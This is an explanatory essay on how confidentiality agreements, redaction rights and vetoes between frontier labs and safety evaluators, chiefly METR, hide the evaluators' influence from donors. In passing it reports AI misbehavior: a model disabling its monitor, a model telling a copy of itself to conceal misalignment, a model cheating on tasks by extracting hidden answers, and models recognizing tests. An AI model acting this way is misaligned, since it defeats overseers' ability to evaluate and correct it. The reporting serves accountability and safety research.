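# Confidentiality agreements that hide AI safety organizations' influence on frontier labs

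## What does confidentiality hide from a donor?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop the most capable AI models. Safety organizations, mostly nonprofits, try to reduce severe risks from AI. They test models, review the labs' risk reports and advise the labs on policy. Much of this work happens under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a party from sharing specified information, sometimes including the contract's existence. Donors fund a good part of this work but often can't see what their money paid for.

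Most of the public record on these organizations concerns METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. By its own account, METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. It accepts no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them. Its income comes mainly from donations by foundations such as Pew and Packard, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and funds that pool gifts from many donors. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit incorporated in 2022, instead charges companies for consulting and caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total, according to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*. METR publishes notes on the conditions of its work, and organizations that publish no such notes may behave quite differently.

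A donor who buys malaria nets can count the nets, and researchers can later measure deaths from malaria. There is no comparable measure of the risk that humanity loses control of AI, because the catastrophe hasn't happened. A year without one would be unsurprising whether the risk were negligible or 5%. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calls the science nascent. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems would try to undermine human control, and when labs report good scores on alignment benchmarks, training may have taught the models to game the tests.

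So donors look one step earlier, at influence on labs. Influence here means a change in what a lab does that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the organization. A delayed release or a corrected risk report is at least an event with a date. METR claims this kind of influence. It says it prototyped an approach in which developers strengthen safeguards as measured capabilities rise, and that many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. Donors can read those policies because they are public, but they can find much less evidence of advice that a lab takes or ignores under an NDA.

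### Five things an agreement can hide

Fernhill, an invented nonprofit with six staff, asks a donor for $500,000. Last spring it tested an unreleased model for a frontier lab and found that the model could switch off the software that monitored it. Fernhill advised the lab to delay the release until engineers had fixed the fault. The lab released the model six weeks late and paid Fernhill $400,000 for the work. A donor who knew all this could form a fair view of Fernhill. Hiding each of these facts would mislead the donor in a different way.

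If the agreement hides the relationship itself, the donor finds a website with two essays, assumes Fernhill is a commentator and funds someone else. METR (2026) describes sorting matters such as its lab relationships, policy work and funding into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR also warns its staff against confirming that they lack access to something, because if they always say "no" when they lack access, declining to answer reveals that they have it. A donor therefore learns almost nothing from silence, since an organization with deep access and one with none can give the same non-answer.

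Suppose instead that the donor knows about the relationship and reads a mild public report from Fernhill, but doesn't know that the lab could have blocked it. The donor then takes the absence of bad news for good news. A right to block publication matters even if the lab never uses it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had held the right to veto the review, which was done for METR, or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced a new arrangement with METR that does not let the company veto publication, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The reviewers had begun work before that, under older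 terms, so without the disclosure many readers would have guessed the terms wrongly.

When the findings are secret, the donor knows that Fernhill spent three months with the lab but can't tell whether it caught the monitoring fault or only edited the lab's writing. The donor then starts to treat access as a sign of competence. FAR.AI acknowledges that NDAs often leave it unable to comment on its engagements, including its results from testing models before release. Secrecy can also cover only part of the work. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Cotra worries that when verdicts are published without their evidence, nobody outside can evaluate the evaluators, which makes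 it easier for a lab to engage a friendly one.

A donor who knows what an organization advised may still not know how the lab responded. If the donor hears that Fernhill recommended a delay and sees that the model came out six weeks late, they will naturally assume that the advice caused the delay, but the lab may have been short of chips. If the lab had instead fixed the fault quietly and released on schedule, the donor would have wrongly concluded that it ignored the advice. FAR.AI points out that its clients decide what to implement and that NDAs can limit what it reports afterwards. Occasionally, outsiders can see some of a lab's response by comparing published documents. For example, METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with an appendix on the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report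 in line with what the updated review anticipated.

A donor who doesn't know about the $400,000 misjudges both Fernhill's independence and its need for funding. The lab was already buying this work, so a gift might mostly save the lab money. FAR.AI says it charges companies for this reason, because it does not want to subsidize private actors. When a payment is public, people can at least argue about it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead an evaluation of its models from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, drew attention to the awkward fact, volunteered by Anthropic,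 that it will pay its own evaluator even though it thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

### Failure, conflicts of interest and mere contact

An NDA that hides an organization's good work also hides botched tests and advice that the lab discarded. The same clause covers advice that did harm, such as a reassuring verdict that led the lab to release a model sooner, or a testing method that helped it build a stronger one. Fernhill could have missed the monitoring fault altogether and still have written, truthfully, that it works with a leading lab and can't discuss the details.

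A donor would also want to know about conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that a standard for independent evaluation from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, requires too little. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the lab at the same time, but has no specific question about recent jobs or pending offers. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". An earlier METR report that covered OpenAI credits a researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Goodfire, which OpenAI has named as an embedded assessor, took investment from Anthropic in 2025, though the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over it.

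None of this shows that anyone slanted a finding. Bak-Coleman compiled the list from public credits, personal websites, investment announcements and, for the job talks, METR's own disclosures. If the evaluation relationship is secret, outsiders can't make such a list because they don't know which names to look up.

Even if Fernhill got permission to show the donor everything, including the contract, emails and calendar, this would prove only that it had contact with the lab. To judge Fernhill's influence, the donor would also need to know what the lab would have done without it, which no document records. The lab's own safety staff or another evaluator might have found the fault in the same week. If they would have found it a month later, Fernhill's influence was to get it fixed a month sooner. That could matter a great deal if the model was about to reach millions of users, and very little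 if it was on an internal server.

Even bodies that operate in the open raise this problem. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group that frontier labs help fund. In an online discussion titled *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, one participant said little can be learned from such a body's existence on paper, and that it would help to know its number of full-time employees, its budget, and who sits on its board. Those details would measure its capacity. The participant also raised the question of influence by asking whether the AI Safety Fund, which seems to sit under the Forum, would have come about without it. METR's two versions of its review of the February risk report are better evidence of influence than a meeting log would be, because a reader can follow the criticism and revision in order. But Anthropic's staff might have made the same corrections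 unprompted.

### The case for confidentiality

METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under what it called a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. In a footnote, METR said it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with outsiders who won't pass them on, and very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks of intellectual property. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI was checking for such leaks, not approving conclusions about safety, and METR didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But METR conceded that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so it asked readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It still considered the evaluation worthwhile as a way to try out third-party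 evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) gives the lab's side. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Instead of publishing everything, Anthropic gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions, so that they in effect inspect the company on the public's behalf. This is a decent argument for withholding some of the evidence, but not for concealing who the evaluator is, on what terms it works or who pays it, because the public needs those facts to decide whether to rely on the evaluator.

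In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), people familiar with the talks between labs and evaluators described concern that evaluators working inside one lab could carry proprietary information to a rival. Another source, who knew of past dealings with the labs, said that what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. A lab can have both commercial and safety reasons for keeping information from rivals. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were aimed at information that could speed up other AI developers, and a donor who fears a race between labs might prefer that such information stay private.

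Security is a narrower reason for confidentiality, and it usually expires. An organization can accept secrecy for this reason and still refuse it when the purpose is to protect a company's commercial interests. FAR.AI, for example, may hold back a publication to prevent a clear safety harm, such as revealing a vulnerability before the developer has patched it, and few people would object to that. But it will not hold one back to spare a particular company competitive harm.

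Candor and access are harder to assess. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and told METR about internal incidents. In some of these, the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR counted this openness in OpenAI's favor. Employees will probably say less if they expect to be quoted in a public report. Сизов reported that, under the October arrangement, Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models. Nobody outside the labs knows whether they would have done so without any control over what was published. FAR.AI has turned down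 contracts that restricted its right to publish, and presumably lost some access as a result.

Some of these reasons justify more secrecy than others. Trade secrets and security can justify withholding parts of a finding, and candor can justify withholding who said what. It is much harder to see how any of them justifies hiding a payment, or hiding a relationship for years. An unannounced model is a fair exception, since naming the lab could reveal its plans, but only until the model is released. Access is the broadest reason, because when a lab grants it only on certain terms, its value can excuse whatever terms the lab insists on, including ones that benefit only the lab.

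Donors will keep hearing claims of influence that they can't check, some of which will be true. How much weight should they give a claim when they can't see the evidence for it, and who benefits when that evidence stays hidden?

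## What do agreements between labs and safety organizations forbid?

A lab's contract with a safety organization can limit what the organization publishes about its evaluations. Publication review lets the lab read a report before it appears, but may not let the lab change it. A right of redaction lets the lab remove particular information, and a veto lets it block the whole report or one of its conclusions. The contract may also determine what the evaluator can tell readers about the lab's use of these powers. Unless readers know that the lab removed four pages, for example, they can't allow for the gap and will take what remains for the whole report.

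Much of what outsiders know about confidentiality clauses comes from short notes that METR attaches to its reports, not from the contracts. METR lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023, and worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the developers' involvement, so it didn't need permission to publish.

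METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. METR (2025) examined one on sabotage, the danger that a model would secretly work against the people using it. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) alongside an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

| Date and work | Who could publish | Could the lab redact? | Could the lab veto? | What METR said, or could say, about removals |
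|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023: pilots on GPT-4 and Claude | METR, under NDA | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| August 2025: GPT-5 | METR, once OpenAI approved | Yes | Yes, by withholding approval | A staff member listed the removals and said they changed no conclusions |
| October 2025 to May 2026: reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | METR | Unclear for the reviews | Unclear | METR commented on Anthropic's redactions to its own reports |
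| May 2026: Frontier Risk Report | METR | Yes, any non-public information about itself | No, but it could leave silently | METR noted only redactions it thought highly relevant to its conclusions |
| June 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol | METR, once OpenAI approved | Yes, through the approval process | Yes, for conclusions that depended on non-public information | METR disclosed OpenAI's rights and said its conclusions hadn't changed |
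| October 14 and 15, 2026: terms announced by METR and Anthropic | METR | Yes, in defined categories | No | METR could comment on redactions |
| October 20, 2026: review of Anthropic's misalignment section | METR | Yes, any part | Yes | METR disclosed the veto and said Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| November 5, 2026: research assessment and companion review | METR | Yes, any non-public information | No, under the October terms | METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |

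The terms have broadly moved in METR's favor, though not steadily. In June 2026 METR accepted that OpenAI had to approve the Sol post, a month after it published an industry report that no company could veto.

### Pilots, not audits

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023. It has since said that it did all of this work under NDA and that none of it was an audit. An auditor normally checks a company against an agreed standard, and other people rely on the verdict. METR was trying to find out whether outside testing could work at all.

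METR has repeated this warning. It said that it had not designed the pilot behind its Frontier Risk Report to provide robust accountability, and it later said much the same of the Sol evaluation. Cotra worries that the current talk of "auditing" labs is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Companies have been readier to use the word. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". A donor who hears that an organization "audits" a frontier lab should ask what the organization actually does.

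METR's list has no entries between the 2023 pilots and GPT-4o in August 2024, a gap of almost 17 months. For much of that time METR seems to have had no special access to unreleased models, though many people who worked on AI safety assumed it did. Rules like METR's current one against confirming a lack of access would make it awkward for an evaluator to correct this sort of mistake.

### What OpenAI could have blocked

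METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 under terms that required OpenAI's approval. Lucas Sato of METR later listed in an online discussion what METR had removed, including some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI six days before publication. Sato said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public report not intended as formal oversight.

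The Sol evaluation, ten months later, was structured similarly, but METR explained the legal position more fully. METR could freely publish any part based only on information that was public by then. OpenAI's legal power therefore covered the non-public material and any conclusions METR drew from it. How much of the evaluation this included depends on how much METR relied on that material.

METR had tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The higher estimate was well beyond the range in which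 METR trusts its tasks, and METR didn't consider either estimate robust.

METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. OpenAI, which had to approve the post, had therefore also supplied some of the evidence for its reassuring conclusion. If those scores had looked alarming and OpenAI had kept them private, it could legally have stopped METR from publishing an alarming conclusion based on them.

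Some evidence suggests that OpenAI respected its informal understanding with METR and didn't use the review in this way. It approved a post that described Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehavior, which a company worried about its image might have tried to soften. But METR's overall verdict on Sol was fairly comfortable for OpenAI. A lab would find an informal understanding much harder to honor if an evaluator wanted to report, just before the planned release date, that a model was too dangerous to release.

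Published reports are also weak evidence of whether labs use their vetoes. When METR says that a lab's review left its conclusions unchanged, it says so in a report that the lab allowed to appear. If a lab had vetoed a report, the note disclosing the veto would probably have gone unpublished too. METR's list of evaluations covers published reports, so it can't show whether this has happened. Nothing in METR's public notes suggests that it has, but donors can't assume that the public record includes every engagement.

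### An industry report with a silent exit

The veto did not apply to the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, using information and model access that each provided. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before planned publication, it sent them a draft as a courtesy and made clear that it was not asking for approval. Their comments led to minor edits for accuracy and some added information.

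METR called this a meaningful improvement on arrangements under which companies had to approve certain reports. However, it had also allowed each company to leave the pilot for any reason, without the public being told, until that company approved the use of any of its non-public information.

Suppose Fernhill assesses five labs under such a clause and finds that four monitor their models adequately and the fifth barely monitors its models at all. The fifth lab reads its private report and withdraws. Fernhill then publishes a truthful report on the other four, and readers conclude that monitoring in the industry is adequate, even though nobody has vetoed or altered anything. Readers of the real report know that four companies stayed to the end, but they can't tell from it whether another company started.

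Participants could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR noted redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgment was subjective. It said that "a number of interesting pieces of color" supporting its key claims were removed without a note.

This affects how to read METR's redaction statement, its public note on whether material was removed and whether its conclusions depend on that material. For this report, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it had noted otherwise. This means that METR didn't think the unmentioned removals mattered much, not that the companies had removed almost nothing. Someone with a different view of the risks, or a donor who wanted to know what METR had found at a particular company, might have thought those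 removals mattered.

### What METR left out by itself

In the same footnote, METR also admitted that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions. This was part of the reason it offered the silent exit. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. METR said that it still stood by its claims and conclusions, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure to assessors and the public.

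A commenter on the report took the footnote as proof that METR had suppressed criticism to protect its relationships, and wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That goes somewhat further than METR's admission. METR said it left out claims because they were weak and beside the point, as any careful author would.

METR mentioned this filter only for unflattering claims and did not say whether it applied the same test to flattering ones. If it let marginal compliments through, the report would have become more favorable to the companies without saying anything false. The missing comparisons between labs are a more definite loss, because a donor trying to detect influence would like to know whether a lab that took an evaluator's advice now monitors its models better than a lab that didn't.

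All of this happened in METR's own drafting and negotiation, so an assurance that a lab's review changed nothing would not cover it. A ban on vetoes would not stop an evaluator who expects to need the lab's cooperation next year from softening a paragraph before the lab sees it.

The labs have little direct financial hold over METR, which takes no money from them and can't accept donations made by their employees or at their employees' direction. They do control its access to unreleased models, which METR can't examine unless the developer agrees. METR lists xAI among the companies that have given it access. Labs that have publicly promised to use outside evaluators may give METR more bargaining power, since they would be embarrassed if their evaluator quit. But a lab with several evaluators can more easily do without one of them, and Anthropic already works with SecureBio and Accenture and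 is in early discussions with several more organizations, including Hugging Face.

### The terms of October 2026

METR and Anthropic announced new terms on October 14 and 15, 2026. Anthropic had started to give a METR team what it called "employee-like access", and METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic would not be able to veto publication, but it could redact information in defined categories, and METR would be free to comment on the redactions. Anthropic also said that evaluators need expertise in how tests of frontier models can go wrong, and that they need to be independent, which rules out holding equity in the company they evaluate.

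METR had already commented on redactions in Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2025 Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its sabotage report. METR asked follow-up questions, obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation, and found the redactions "justified on balance". METR again saw an unredacted version for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on even more private material, including five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where this evidence had informed its conclusions.

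These reviews let the public hear from someone outside the company who had seen the missing material. They also show how a reviewer's influence can be hidden in unpublished drafts. In the October 2025 exercise, Anthropic revised its report and METR revised its review several times as a result of their exchange. If METR's questions led Anthropic to drop a bad argument at that stage, that is the kind of influence a donor wants to fund, but the published text alone would not reveal it.

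The October 20 review still came under the older terms. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. They made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback, mostly to wording, with some improvement to methodology. None of this looks sinister, and good reviewers should welcome feedback that improves their methodology. But a donor who had read the announcement and then the review could have assumed from the publication date that METR's reviewers had far deeper access than they did.

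METR published its research assessment and the companion review on November 5. The terms announced in October had confined redaction to defined categories, but METR reported that Anthropic "had rights to redact any non-public information in this post." Anyone who relied on the October announcement, made three weeks earlier, would have expected a narrower right. METR may have been summarizing the contract loosely, or the contract may define the categories so widely that they cover nearly all non-public information.

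A right to redact anything non-public can remove much of what makes a report persuasive, but it is weaker than a veto. OpenAI could have blocked a conclusion in the Sol evaluation if it depended on private evidence. In the November assessment, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions even where it couldn't show the evidence. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material, so readers could know if evidence was missing.

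That freedom has limits. METR said that some of the redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the sensitive information Anthropic had asked it to remove. METR's assurance covered its highest-level conclusions. It's less clear how far Anthropic's rights extended to intermediate findings, such as an evaluator might make about a weak safeguard or a team's wrong estimate. A donor who wants to know whether METR changed a lab's practice would often care more about these findings.

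Still, the companion review offers some evidence that the terms worked. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was therefore able to publish a disagreement about whether Anthropic had correctly applied its own safety policy. One case can't establish how Anthropic would react to a much more damaging conclusion, but it is better evidence than a written promise alone.

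### Rules for METR's own staff

Safety organizations can also impose secrecy themselves. METR publicly described its own confidentiality policy in February 2026. The policy's six levels cover more than models, so METR can treat policy advice as confidential even when no unreleased model is involved.

The policy also limits what staff may say about labs. They should base any comment rigorously on public information and say so. They may make specific points, for example that a lab's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that METR found one lab's model better than another's at general autonomy tasks. Except in official communication, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no lab has a model close to being able to do a certain task. Such a statement from someone who has seen unreleased models could reveal what those models can do.

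METR trains new staff one to one, with mock questioning, and keeps a log of slips and near-misses. It warns them about calendar entries that reveal names, thin walls, and public prediction markets on topics where they may have inside knowledge. Staff are supposed to use a model's codename even when both people in the conversation know which model it is.

This is sensible for an organization that holds other companies' secrets, and METR deserves some credit for publishing it. But it makes informal inquiries less useful. A donor who asks a METR researcher over dinner whether a certain lab takes safety seriously should get an answer drawn from public sources, however much more the researcher knows. The donor therefore can't tell from a warm or guarded answer whether the private evidence is good or bad.

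The secrecy also applies inside METR. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see the model's outputs from it, and METR restricts access to sensitive policy projects in a similar way. A colleague on another team may sincerely believe the work changed a lab's decision without having seen the evidence. METR shares its own methods, tasks and infrastructure more widely among staff and eventually publishes much of this, so outsiders can judge its technical competence more easily than its dealings with labs.

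METR noted that its measures could change after February 17, 2026. The six levels predate the October terms. METR's internal rules may also bar some employees from discussing something even if a lab permits it.

### Other evaluators

Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute may have accepted quite different restrictions from METR's, since they differ from METR in what they test and how they are funded. Even a single lab can offer different terms to different evaluators. Anthropic named METR and SecureBio in the same announcement, but that does not establish that SecureBio has the same rights as METR to publish or to comment on redactions.

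FAR.AI refuses contracts that restrict its right to publish, which is a firmer public position than most of METR's past agreements reflected, yet it still accepts NDAs about particular engagements. These two commitments can be compatible, since an organization can remain free to publish general research while staying silent about a client. But a donor who read only about the refusals would probably overestimate how much FAR.AI can reveal.

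Google had independent groups test Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, and the public description of the terms is again incomplete. Google gave the groups several weeks of access to a version of the model, let them turn safety filters down or off, and paid them for their time. The groups designed their own methods and checked in regularly with Google's teams. These details don't establish whether a group that found something alarming could have published it over Google's objection.

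The UK AI Security Institute is connected to METR as well as to the labs. METR lists the institute as both a partner and a funder. A donor who asked the institute for an independent opinion of METR would be asking an organization that already supports it, though the institute may have decided to support METR after looking carefully at its work.

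## What can outsiders learn from redacted findings?

A redacted report is most useful to a donor when someone independent has read the full version and written publicly about the redactions. METR has done this several times with Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. A donor can sometimes work out what METR changed by comparing METR's reviews with each other and with what Anthropic published.

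### Five redactions in a sabotage report

In early 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version. It gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four of the cuts and "public safety reasons" for the fifth. METR checked these reasons against the removed text.

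METR accepted the intellectual property label on four of the redacted passages, although one of them was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. For the fifth, cut for public safety, it would have preferred a label that also mentioned operational security. METR judged that publishing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released some information in one passage with little downside. The missing text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

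That is fairly reassuring about the five passages, but Anthropic also gave METR information in private correspondence that never appeared in the report, and some of it changed METR's mind. For example, METR had marked it as a significant issue that Anthropic gave too little information on whether its training environments rewarded models for seeking power. Anthropic then told METR more about its automated scans of those environments and the human checks on them, and METR downgraded the issue to minor. METR also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments.

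METR dropped another criticism altogether. It had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. Anthropic gave METR some information about the cause, which METR didn't publish. Anthropic also said privately that its experiments on how well the model could hide a suspicious side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at hiding one than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's skill at hiding things and slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained errors nobody had caught.

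METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave each of these facts out of the report. Its favorable judgment therefore covers the five marked cuts but not the correspondence, which seems to have changed its opinions more. The correspondence also makes influence harder to judge, because when a criticism disappears between two drafts of a review, the lab may have fixed the problem or persuaded the evaluator that there was none. METR's labels let readers distinguish these cases, at least for the issues it marked as resolved or reduced by private correspondence.

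METR published two reviews because it had received two versions of the report, one on February 11 and another on March 3. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version, but it told readers to refer to its review of the February version because that review covered the report as originally received. METR described the differences between the two reviews in an appendix. If it had published only its review of the March version, readers could not have seen the earlier report's weaknesses or any part METR played in fixing them.

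The executive summaries of the two reviews are almost identical. In both, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was that Opus 4.6 may have recognized Anthropic's tests as tests, which would make good behavior in them less informative. Any changes Anthropic made between February and March had not settled that objection. In the March review, METR was still uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. It also admitted that it would have been less confident in its overall verdict if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

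A donor can infer from this that METR was able to press a substantial disagreement in public, but not whether Anthropic acted on it. METR recommended deeper work on whether models notice they are being tested and whether they can disguise misaligned reasoning. A donor could look for such work in Anthropic's later reports, but finding it wouldn't show that METR was responsible, because many people outside METR were asking for it too.

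### A conclusion the evidence didn't support

METR was much harsher in its May 2026 review of the section on the automation of research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February risk report. METR did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's claim that its models up to and including Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. It had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research a great deal before automating it fully, which might be dangerous in itself.

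METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the fact that no one had publicly reported the model automating a key field. A donor who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk would miss nearly everything METR had contributed.

METR published both its original and its updated review, so readers can follow events from Anthropic's claim to METR's objection to the expected correction. The miscounted answer is the clearest example because it was a definite mistake in a published document, and anyone can check whether a later version still contains it. If Fernhill could point to something this easy to check, its donor wouldn't have to take much on trust.

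But the comparison can't show that Anthropic would have left the mistake uncorrected without METR. Anthropic has its own internal reviewers, the Alignment Stress-Testing team. After the pilot exercise that led to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic wrote that the work had included "multiple rounds of revision" in cooperation with both that team and METR. This is good evidence of METR's involvement because it comes from the lab, but outsiders can't tell from it how much each group contributed.

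The comparison also shows influence on a document, and that influence may not have changed how Anthropic trained or released its models. Opus 4.6 had been public for months when the May review came out, and METR and Anthropic agreed on the overall conclusion. A better survey could still matter a lot for a later model if it revealed a dangerous ability that the old survey would have missed. A donor would want to know whether Anthropic ran such a survey and whether any decision depended on the answers.

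The February report also shows that counting redactions is a bad way to judge openness, because a company can avoid redactions by leaving sensitive material out of a report. This report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on. But METR noted in its updated review that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and gave readers only summaries of it. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

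### The November assessment

The missing evidence mattered far more for METR's assessment, published on November 5, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also gave METR free model access, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

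METR called the access unprecedented, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR also neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, and worked from records and conversations instead.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave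 1.4.

A skeptic could thus look at the public numbers alone and think that not much has changed. METR leaned toward two partly because of evidence it couldn't publish. Its report included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It could publish the benchmark trend and some of what staff told it. According to Bot Mutiny, the table listed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but couldn't describe. METR said that every redaction important to its conclusions was either listed in this table or described elsewhere in the report.

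A list of withheld evidence is better than nothing because it shows readers what kind of evidence the lab has, but it doesn't show which conclusions that evidence supports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, but would accept the redactions if there would otherwise have been no report. He also took METR to be implying that its public argument was only the part it was allowed to make, and that its full case was stronger. He may be right, but readers shouldn't assume that all the withheld evidence supports faster progress. METR also said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to put it together.

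The cause of the acceleration is even harder to check. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026 and called this judgment substantially uncertain. Cotra (2026) observed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for thinking AI was mainly responsible had been redacted. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, so was in much the same position as any other reader.

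Cotra's post does show how much an outsider can infer from the unredacted findings. AI progress depends on the computing power used for training and on better algorithms. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. So if overall progress has doubled, algorithmic progress must have more than doubled. If algorithms and computing power had contributed equally before, for example, algorithmic progress would have had to triple. Cotra used a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

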